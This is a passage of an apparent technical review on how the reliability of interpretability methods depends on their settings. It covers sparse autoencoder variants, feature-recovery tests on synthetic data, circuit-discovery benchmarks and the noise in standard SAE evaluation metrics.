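# How the reliability of interpretability methods depends on model size, training data and sparsity settings

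## Interpretability methods and the settings they depend on

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture, training text and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Training produces those rules as billions of numerical weights, which people cannot understand just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the rules. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

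An interpretability tool's results can change with its own settings, and with the size and training text of the network it is applied to. We call the network under study the subject model to distinguish it from the tool, which is often a small neural network itself.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpreting the numbers one at a time, as neurons, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for images of both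 cats and cars.

Most researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead of single neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each concept as a direction and the strength of the concept as a distance along it, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum:

activation ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one feature, a property or concept that the subject model represents (such as "this text is in French"), and each a is the strength of that feature on a given input. Early support for the idea that features are directions came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

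Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. They list cases that count against the strong version, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B appear to arrange in a circle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that one-dimensional features compressed into a layer could also produce a circle. Still, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

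Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but each piece covers one model, one layer, one definition of the feature and one dataset, and Lee and colleagues show how much results can depend on these choices. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one set of king-and-queen analogies and below 30% on a larger set. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers using the network's activations were 62–75% accurate at telling whether a stone was black or white. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone". The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone it was rather than its color.

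A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts, or features, than that. Superposition is the idea that networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference stays small only when features are sparse, so that few are active at once.

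Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. A simple nonlinear rule counts the first feature as present if h is positive and the second as present if h is negative. The rule fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 89% if each feature is present a tenth of the time and 99% if each is present a hundredth of the time. A linear readout recovers 50% however rare the features are, so a low score from a linear readout does not prove that a feature is missing.

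### Sparse autoencoders

If the subject model packs its features in this way, one might hope to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this without labels. Researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation x from a few active units out of a large set. The units go by the name of latents, since whether any of them matches a feature of the subject model is exactly what is in doubt. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

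z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the subject model's activation space. Researchers hope that the columns of D match the feature directions w and that the entries of z match the strengths a.

An SAE's dictionary width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Widths have grown quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

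Training minimises a loss that usually has this form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. Explained variance, a common way to report it, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. S(z) penalizes active latents, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty. At a fixed width, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. The main SAE variants impose sparsity in different ways.

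- ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of all latent activations.
- JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, zero every value below a threshold learned for each latent, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
- TopK SAEs, the kind that Gao and colleagues used, keep the k largest values on each input and need no penalty.
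- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it; on language models they combine this with BatchTopK.

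An L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as on whether it fires, so training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one pushes all activations downwards, an effect known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose true value is 1 and a penalty coefficient λ of 1. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + z. This is smallest at z = ½, so the SAE underestimates the feature by half, even though z = 1 would reconstruct it perfectly.

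SAE variants also differ in whether a researcher can set L0 directly. TopK and BatchTopK fix L0 in advance, though BatchTopK fixes only the average. With L1 and JumpReLU, the researcher sets the sparsity coefficient λ and can measure the resulting L0 only after training, so comparing SAEs at equal L0 requires a series of training runs. The BatchTopK paper criticises an earlier evaluation for comparing SAEs whose L0 differed substantially, because it used the JumpReLU SAEs that came closest to the target L0.

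### Probes, steering and circuit discovery

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations labeled for a concept that the researcher has already named. The classifiers in the Othello study were probes. High accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations. Shi and colleagues note that a broad range of properties can be read linearly even from networks with random weights, so a probe can succeed on a property that the subject model never uses. A probe can also do badly because the researcher defined the concept in the wrong terms, as happened in the Othello study.

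Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds a direction to the subject model's activations as it runs and checks whether the output changes. The direction may come from a probe, from the difference between average activations on two kinds of text, or from an SAE's decoder. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of one SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's model, and its output turned to the Golden Gate Bridge. The effect of steering depends on both the layer and the strength used. Lee and colleagues collect studies of sentiment and of removing toxic language in which the effect was largest in the middle layers and declined towards the end of the network.

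Circuit discovery looks for the parts of the subject model that carry out a particular task. A standard example is indirect-object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". Researchers switch off individual components or connections, or replace their activations with ones from a different sentence, and keep the ones whose removal makes the model's answer worse. The parts they keep form the circuit, and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task by itself. The result depends on what replaces a removed component (zero, an average, or a value from another input) and on how much worse the answer must get for a part to be kept, which determines the circuit's size.

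A circuit can also consist of latents. To study such circuits, researchers often use transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a network block's output from its input. The connections between a transcoder's latents are easier to calculate than those inside the original block. However, Shi and colleagues stress that these connections describe the subject model only to the extent that the transcoder computes the same thing as the block it replaces.

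### Why these methods count as heuristics

Researchers chose objectives for these methods that looked plausible and kept them because the output made sense to the people who inspected it, not because of a proof that the methods find the right answer. An SAE's loss rewards sparse reconstruction, but the goal is to find the subject model's own features, and nothing guarantees that a low loss achieves this. Gao and colleagues similarly treat a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as only a means to their end goal, which is to find features that are useful in applications.

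An example based on one in the Matryoshka paper illustrates the problem. Suppose the subject model represents three colours and three shapes as six orthogonal unit vectors, and each input is one coloured shape. An SAE with six latents can learn the six features and use two of them per input. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one latent for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue square", and use only one per input. Both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the nine-latent solution is sparser and also has a lower L1 penalty. If decoder columns have length 1, as is customary, the L1 norm of the latent activations is √2 ≈ 1.41 with one merged latent and 2 with two separate latents. The loss is therefore lower for a dictionary that contains none of the six features. The extra width makes this solution possible, which is one reason a larger SAE is not necessarily better.

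An infinitely wide SAE could meet its training objective without revealing any structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that, with one active latent per input, it could reconstruct perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible activation.

Training can also produce an SAE that reconstructs its input well but learns the wrong directions. On artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a BatchTopK SAE that found only 3 of 3,200 true features, and Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, saw nearly perfect reconstruction in 200 runs, none of which fully recovered the true features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

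*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* argues that work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) does not depend on superposition being true, because a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be a useful basis for studying a model even if it missed part of the computation. This seems right about usefulness, but researchers who rely on it give up the claim that the latents are the model's own features. They then have to show usefulness separately for each application, on the model and data in question.

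### Four senses of reliability

A method may be reliable in the sense that it correctly identifies the features or mechanism in a model. Checking this requires ground truth, meaning features that are known because the experimenter put them there, and nobody has this for an ordinary language model.

Repeatability is much easier to check. A researcher trains the same SAE twice, changing only the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), and counts how many latents appear in both runs. A method can have poor repeatability even if it does well on other measures. For example, Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained purely to preserve the subject model's output. These SAEs kept the model's behaviour closer to the original than standard SAEs did, but their latents differed from one seed to the next.

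Another test of a finding is whether it predicts the effect of an intervention. If a neuron detects French, removing it should hurt the model's French. In a study that Shi and colleagues discuss, removing a neuron that detected French raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

Finally, a finding may not hold on new data or new models. Lee and colleagues regard this as a particular difficulty for the field because the models it studies keep changing. Physicists can gather evidence for a hypothesis over decades because the physical laws they study stay the same, but a language model may be out of date soon after someone has explained it.

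These properties are largely independent. In the example of the coloured shapes, a "red triangle" latent could reappear with every seed, and adding its direction to the activations could well make the model produce red triangles, even though the latent is not one of the model's features. Conversely, a method could be correct about one model and uninformative about the next. Shi and colleagues make a finer division into six levels of claim, from "some decoder can read this feature" to "this account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to", and ask for separate evidence at each level.

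### The settings

Without guarantees, researchers rely on sweeps, which are sets of runs in which they vary one or more settings and hold the rest fixed. Some settings belong to the interpretability method and others to the model being studied. The two are easy to confuse because "sparsity" and "training data" can refer to either.

| Setting | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Method | Average number of latents active on one input |
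| Dictionary width | Method | Total number of latents |
| Fitting data | Method | Amount and kind of text behind the activations that the SAE learns from |
| Seed | Method | Source of the random choices, such as the SAE's starting weights |
| Size | Subject model | Number of parameters |
| Architecture | Subject model | How the network's parts connect, for example as a transformer or a recurrent network |
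| Training data | Subject model | Text that the network itself learned from |
| Weight sparsity | Subject model | Share of the network's own connections that are zero |

The layer from which researchers collect activations is also a setting of the method, and in published studies they usually fix it early on. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

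The choice of L0 affects which latents an SAE learns. In the coloured-shapes example, the pressure towards fewer active latents favoured the merged ones. The data used to fit the SAE also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on how chat models refuse harmful requests, in which SAEs fitted to general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusal, while SAEs fitted to chat-formatted text had them. They call this dependence on data undesirable in a method that people had hoped would find a network's fundamental units.

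The subject model's training data affects what the network learns to represent. In a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that Lee and colleagues summarise, relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, had linear representations. The researchers found none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Architecture also affects representation. One type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers, whereas an SAE is designed to find straight lines. Engineers can also impose weight sparsity, by penalising nonzero weights during training or removing small ones afterwards, in the hope of making the network easier to interpret.

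The settings of the subject model and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) also interact. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger subject models needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Moving to a larger model therefore worsens reconstruction if the SAE's width stays fixed, and widening the SAE to compensate means that two settings have changed.

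## Testing a method on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers start with artificial activations. They choose some features, combine them to create the activations, train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these activations, and count how many of the original features it finds.

### Generating the data and measuring recovery

Most generators take the linear representation hypothesis literally and build each activation x as a sparse sum of m feature vectors:

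x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + bₘcₘfₘ

Each f is a feature's direction, usually a random vector of length 1. Each b is 1 if the feature is active on this input and 0 otherwise, and each c is the feature's strength. The SAE receives only x. The experimenter sets the probability p that each feature is active, so the expected number of active features is the sum of these probabilities. If there are more features than dimensions, the data contain superposition by construction.

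After training, the experimenter calculates the cosine similarity between every decoder column and every true feature. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. There are two common ways to turn these numbers into a score.

- Best-match cosine similarity takes, for each true feature, the highest cosine that any latent achieves. Researchers then average over the features, or count the share above a threshold such as 0.8.
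- One-to-one matching pairs each latent with at most one feature, using the pairing with the highest total similarity. The average over the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

Suppose there are three true features at right angles to each other, and an SAE has learned three latents. Latents A and B both point along f₁, while C points halfway between f₂ and f₃. The cosines are:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
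|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best matches for the three features have cosines of 1, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.80. One-to-one matching can use C only once. It pairs A with f₁ and C with f₂, which leaves B for f₃ at a cosine of 0, so the MCC is (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.8, the SAE has recovered one feature out of three. The best-match average is the highest score because it counts the merged latent C twice and ignores the duplicate B. MCC can also overstate recovery when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, because the unpaired features do not lower the score.

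Random latents score above zero on both measures. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random latents has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given feature, so an average of 0.4 would mean that the SAE had learned very little.

### Recovery with the correct width and sparsity

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used synthetic data with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. This ratio of 32 features per dimension is typical of SAEs for real models, whereas earlier synthetic tests had mostly used about two. On average, 20 features were active on each input, with strengths varying around 1. It trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20), which nobody could do for a language model.

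In the first version of the data, each feature was active on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three architectures recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The 3 features that BatchTopK found are those it matched with a latent at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The paper's explanation is that TopK allows exactly 20 latents on every input, which leaves training less room to settle on another solution. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One might have expected the opposite result, because the number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to that variation.

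In the second version, feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models. The most common feature was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

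Plascencia's 200 runs never recovered the full set of features, but their SAEs were far from the correct sparsity. The runs used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions, and a feature counted as recovered only if its cosine similarity reached 0.95. An average input had at most eight active features, while the SAEs used at least 75 latents. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct its input almost perfectly without having learned any of the features. The runs therefore show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of feature recovery when L0 is far too high, but they show less about what an SAE can recover at the right L0.

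An SAE might fail because its decoder has learned the wrong directions, or because its encoder does not correctly identify which of them are active. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by replacing the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input. With the true directions, the algorithm recovered the active features almost perfectly at every scale tested. With the directions that an SAE had learned, it still fell short of that result. The main problem in these experiments was therefore the learned directions.

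### Why rare features are lost

An SAE's loss is an average over inputs, so failing to represent a feature raises the loss by roughly the feature's frequency times its squared strength. In the long-tailed data above, the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of common features can therefore reduce the loss more than one that represents a rare feature perfectly.

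Rare features also take longer to learn. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition. When each was absent from 99%, 82% did. This happened because training ran for a fixed number of steps, and features that rarely appeared in a batch produced too few gradients for the network to finish learning them.

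More training can fix this second problem but not the first, which comes from the loss, so it is worth extending a run before blaming the method. At the most successful setting for 256 latents, Plascencia doubled the number of updates from 200,000 to 400,000, and the median best-match cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

All features were equally common in the first version of the *Sanity Checks* data, so rarity cannot explain the failures there. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic tests that SAEs generally cannot recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. TopK's near-perfect score suggests that features active on one input in 160 can be sparse enough, at least for that architecture.

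### SynthSAEBench: hierarchy, correlation and unequal frequencies

Synthetic features that switch on and off independently imitate language poorly, because a text about poodles, for example, is always also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger generator that includes such dependencies, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time.

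Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active at once, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, and the generator adds weak random correlations between features.

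The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so the experimenters could run five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. Chanin (2026) later used the same generator in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to check the metrics that researchers apply to SAEs for real models.

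Besides MCC, the benchmark measures how well each latent detects its matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activated, and F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but scored badly on both MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not fully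 extract.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed the generator one property at a time.

| Change to the data | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More superposition (fewer dimensions) | Explained variance fell, except for Matching Pursuit SAEs, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell |
| Stronger correlations between features | Explained variance rose for most SAEs, F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend |
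| More varied patterns of correlation | Almost none |
| Lower frequencies for all features | Little change in the ranking of SAEs |
| More variable feature strengths | MCC rose, while F1 and explained variance fell |
| Deeper trees with fewer branches | Little change in the ranking of SAEs |

Several of these changes moved reconstruction and feature quality in opposite directions. With stronger correlations, an SAE can reconstruct better by merging features that tend to appear together, like the "red triangle" latents described earlier. Matching Pursuit SAEs seem to exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions, which become more common as superposition increases. Both changes would look like improvements to a researcher who measured only explained variance.

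Matryoshka SAEs kept their advantage across these changes, but not in another team's experiments. *Sanity Checks* tested four architectures on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The average best-match cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka at an L0 of 20, and 0.83 and 0.38 at an L0 of 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report results for TopK. They scored SAEs by one-to-one matching, and they trained their Matryoshka SAEs with an extra loss term of their own that revives unused latents. Any of these differences could matter, so the ranking of architectures is a weaker result than the finding that none of them recovers every feature.

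### Transformers with planted circuits

Testing a circuit discovery method requires a transformer whose circuit is already known. The tool Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, but the result is unlike a trained network because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect-object identification.

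The experimenters assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer. They run the program on one input, but replace the result of one step with the value that step has on another input. They make the same swap with the activation of the matching component, and train the transformer to give the same output as the program.

Components without an assigned step can still influence the answer, so InterpBench adds a penalty whenever swapping the activation of such a component changes the output. Training of the 16 main models continued until swaps gave the right output on every validation input, both for components with an assigned step and for those without one. Their weights resemble those of ordinary trained transformers much more than the weights of Tracr models do.

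The main comparison covered three families of methods on these 16 models:

- ACDC replaces the activation passing along each connection and discards the connections that have little effect.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much cheaper. A variant with integrated gradients averages over several points for a better estimate.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections it can switch off.

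ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, did not show which was better. EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted missing and false connections in circuits found for the same 16 models and the indirect-object model. EAP with integrated gradients averaged 2.98 errors per circuit, plain EAP 3.61, and the paper's own regression method 3.16. Missing connections made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors, so on this benchmark a discovered circuit is more likely to be incomplete than to contain false connections.

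Some of these results may be due to how InterpBench makes its models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their transformers were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy on the swaps. This could explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, did badly. The planted circuits may also be slightly wrong, because setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output. However, replacing those components with their average activation had no effect, and many researchers distrust the zeroing test. Each model also performs only one small task, so it has too few features to be a useful test for SAEs.

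### What a synthetic result implies about real models

If a method recovers the features in a synthetic test, it works on activations that resemble the generator's, but the test cannot show whether a language model's activations do. Failure seems more informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails when every feature is linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about circuits. Both arguments assume that the synthetic problem is at least as easy as the real one in every way that matters, and there are reasons to doubt this.

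One is that the synthetic data may have too few dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a standard result that, with k of m features active, one needs on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions to work out which ones they are:

| Setting | Features | Active at once | k ln(m/k) | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 100 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |
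| Hypothetical language model | 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 | 4,096 |

The formula omits a constant factor, so it gives only an approximate boundary. But the *Sanity Checks* data have much less room for their features than the other two cases, so the three failing architectures may have faced a harder problem than a real model would pose. SynthSAEBench has more room, but its features may still overlap more than a real model's. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random features would overlap less than that in a model with 6,000 dimensions.

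Features in the synthetic data may also be arranged differently from those in a language model. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in the activations and can miss concepts arranged differently. A method could therefore fail on synthetic data with random feature directions and do better on a language model, or the reverse.

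*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that independent features are too simple a model of real activations. The team built artificial activations from SAE latents and measured how GPT-2 responded to small disturbances of them. The artificial activations behaved much like real ones only when the team controlled how many latents they combined and how similar their directions were. Even then, small disturbances changed the output more readily than they did around real activations.

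Synthetic results have a mixed record of predicting what happens on real models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several known patterns, including the good performance of Matryoshka SAEs on a standard set of tests for real models and the advantage of probes over SAEs. But researchers already knew about these patterns, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. TopK's large lead in the synthetic *Sanity Checks* experiment did not appear on Gemma 2 2B, where partly random versions of the TopK SAE remained competitive with the trained one, as they did for other architectures. *Sanity Checks* concludes that the lead was an artefact of the simplified data.

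Some failures are informative however realistic the generator is. Three SAE architectures explained two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features, so explained variance alone cannot show that an SAE has found the right ones. A failure is also more informative about a method when another method succeeds on the same data, because the data must then contain the answer. The probes in SynthSAEBench and Barin-Pacela and colleagues' search algorithm both succeeded, but the probes were given the correct labels and the search algorithm was given the true directions. TopK was given only the correct width and L0, which the three failing SAEs also had. Its success is therefore the best evidence that they did not fail on equally common features simply because the task was impossible.

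## Measuring quality on real models: noise, validity and random baselines

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by proxy metrics, which score properties that a good SAE should have. If these scores rise as sparsity or model size changes, the SAEs may have improved, but the rise may also come from noise in the scoring or from the metric responding to something other than learned features.

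### The SAEBench metrics

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures on a suite of eight metrics that has become the standard. Most earlier work had compared SAEs only on how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. One of the eight metrics still measures reconstruction, by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the model's loss is normally 3, rises to 12 when zeros replace the activations, and is 3.3 with the reconstructions, the SAE has recovered (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3), or 97%, of the loss.

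Five others recur in what follows.

- Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as "this text is in French", and finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it. The score is the accuracy of a linear probe on those latents alone, usually with k = 1. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and tunes each probe more carefully.
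- Automated interpretation uses a language model to describe a latent from texts that activate it. A second model call then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.
- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact and leave others alone. The experimenters encode the word "Paris", overwrite a learned selection of its latents with the values for "Tokyo", and feed the result back into the subject model. The score averages how often the model now places Paris in Japan and how often it still gives French as the language spoken there.
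- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for one attribute, such as profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. The experimenters switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's lost accuracy on profession returns.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes and switches off the latents most important to one of them. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others.

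Of the remaining two metrics, one measures a failure in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers, and the other measures the ability to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model.

The scores have different baselines. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing. In automated interpretation, ten of the 14 test texts are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time if none of the ten activated the latent. On RAVEL, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the target fact and would always preserve the others.

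Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of the other scores. At the usual L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption (the failure just mentioned), RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some of their metrics were noisy and that probing scores fell within a narrow range, but they did not measure how large a meaningful difference would be.

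### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, measured this in an audit published in May 2026. The audit covered the five metrics above, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately. In the first test, which isolated noise, Chanin scored the same public SAE five times with different seeds. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and was fitted to layer 12 of Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Because the SAE stayed the same, any differences between scores came from the scoring procedure, for example from which latents it happened to sample.

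Suppose the five scores have a standard deviation s, and a researcher scores two SAEs once each. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × s to stand out from noise at the usual 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the matching value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

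minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Mean score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
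| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the average score. RAVEL's overall score varies very little between runs, although the two scores it averages vary more, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The procedure selects latents that do well on both scores together, so a run that changes the target fact more often probably also disturbs the other facts more often, and the two effects cancel in the average.

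*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports one-latent probing accuracies of 0.72 for a trained SAE and 0.69 for an SAE with a random decoder. The paper used the original five datasets, where the minimum gap is 0.035, so a single pair of scores 0.03 apart would not show that the trained SAE was better. With sae-probes, a gap of 0.03 would be more than seven times the minimum.

That comparison is only a rough guide, because the published figures are averages over three seeds. For such averages, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.02, which the gap exceeds. (The audit states 1.6s, which does not follow from the formula.) However, s measures only the variation from scoring one SAE repeatedly. The scores in *Sanity Checks* varied more than that across its three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the random-decoder one. With that much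 variation, the difference between the two was not significant in the paper's own test.

On three other public SAEs, the standard deviation for one-latent probing was 0.003 to 0.006, which would put the single-seed threshold between about 0.012 and 0.024. Whether a gap of 0.03 counts as real therefore depends on the SAE as well as the number of seeds. A gap below the threshold means that the comparison needs more seeds or a less noisy metric, not that the two SAEs are equally good.

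### Following the scores through training

A metric with low noise could still return the same wrong answer every time. Chanin's second test relied on the assumption that an SAE should get better as it trains. Chanin scored 28 checkpoints from each of four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training, using one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 50 and one of each at an L0 of 100.

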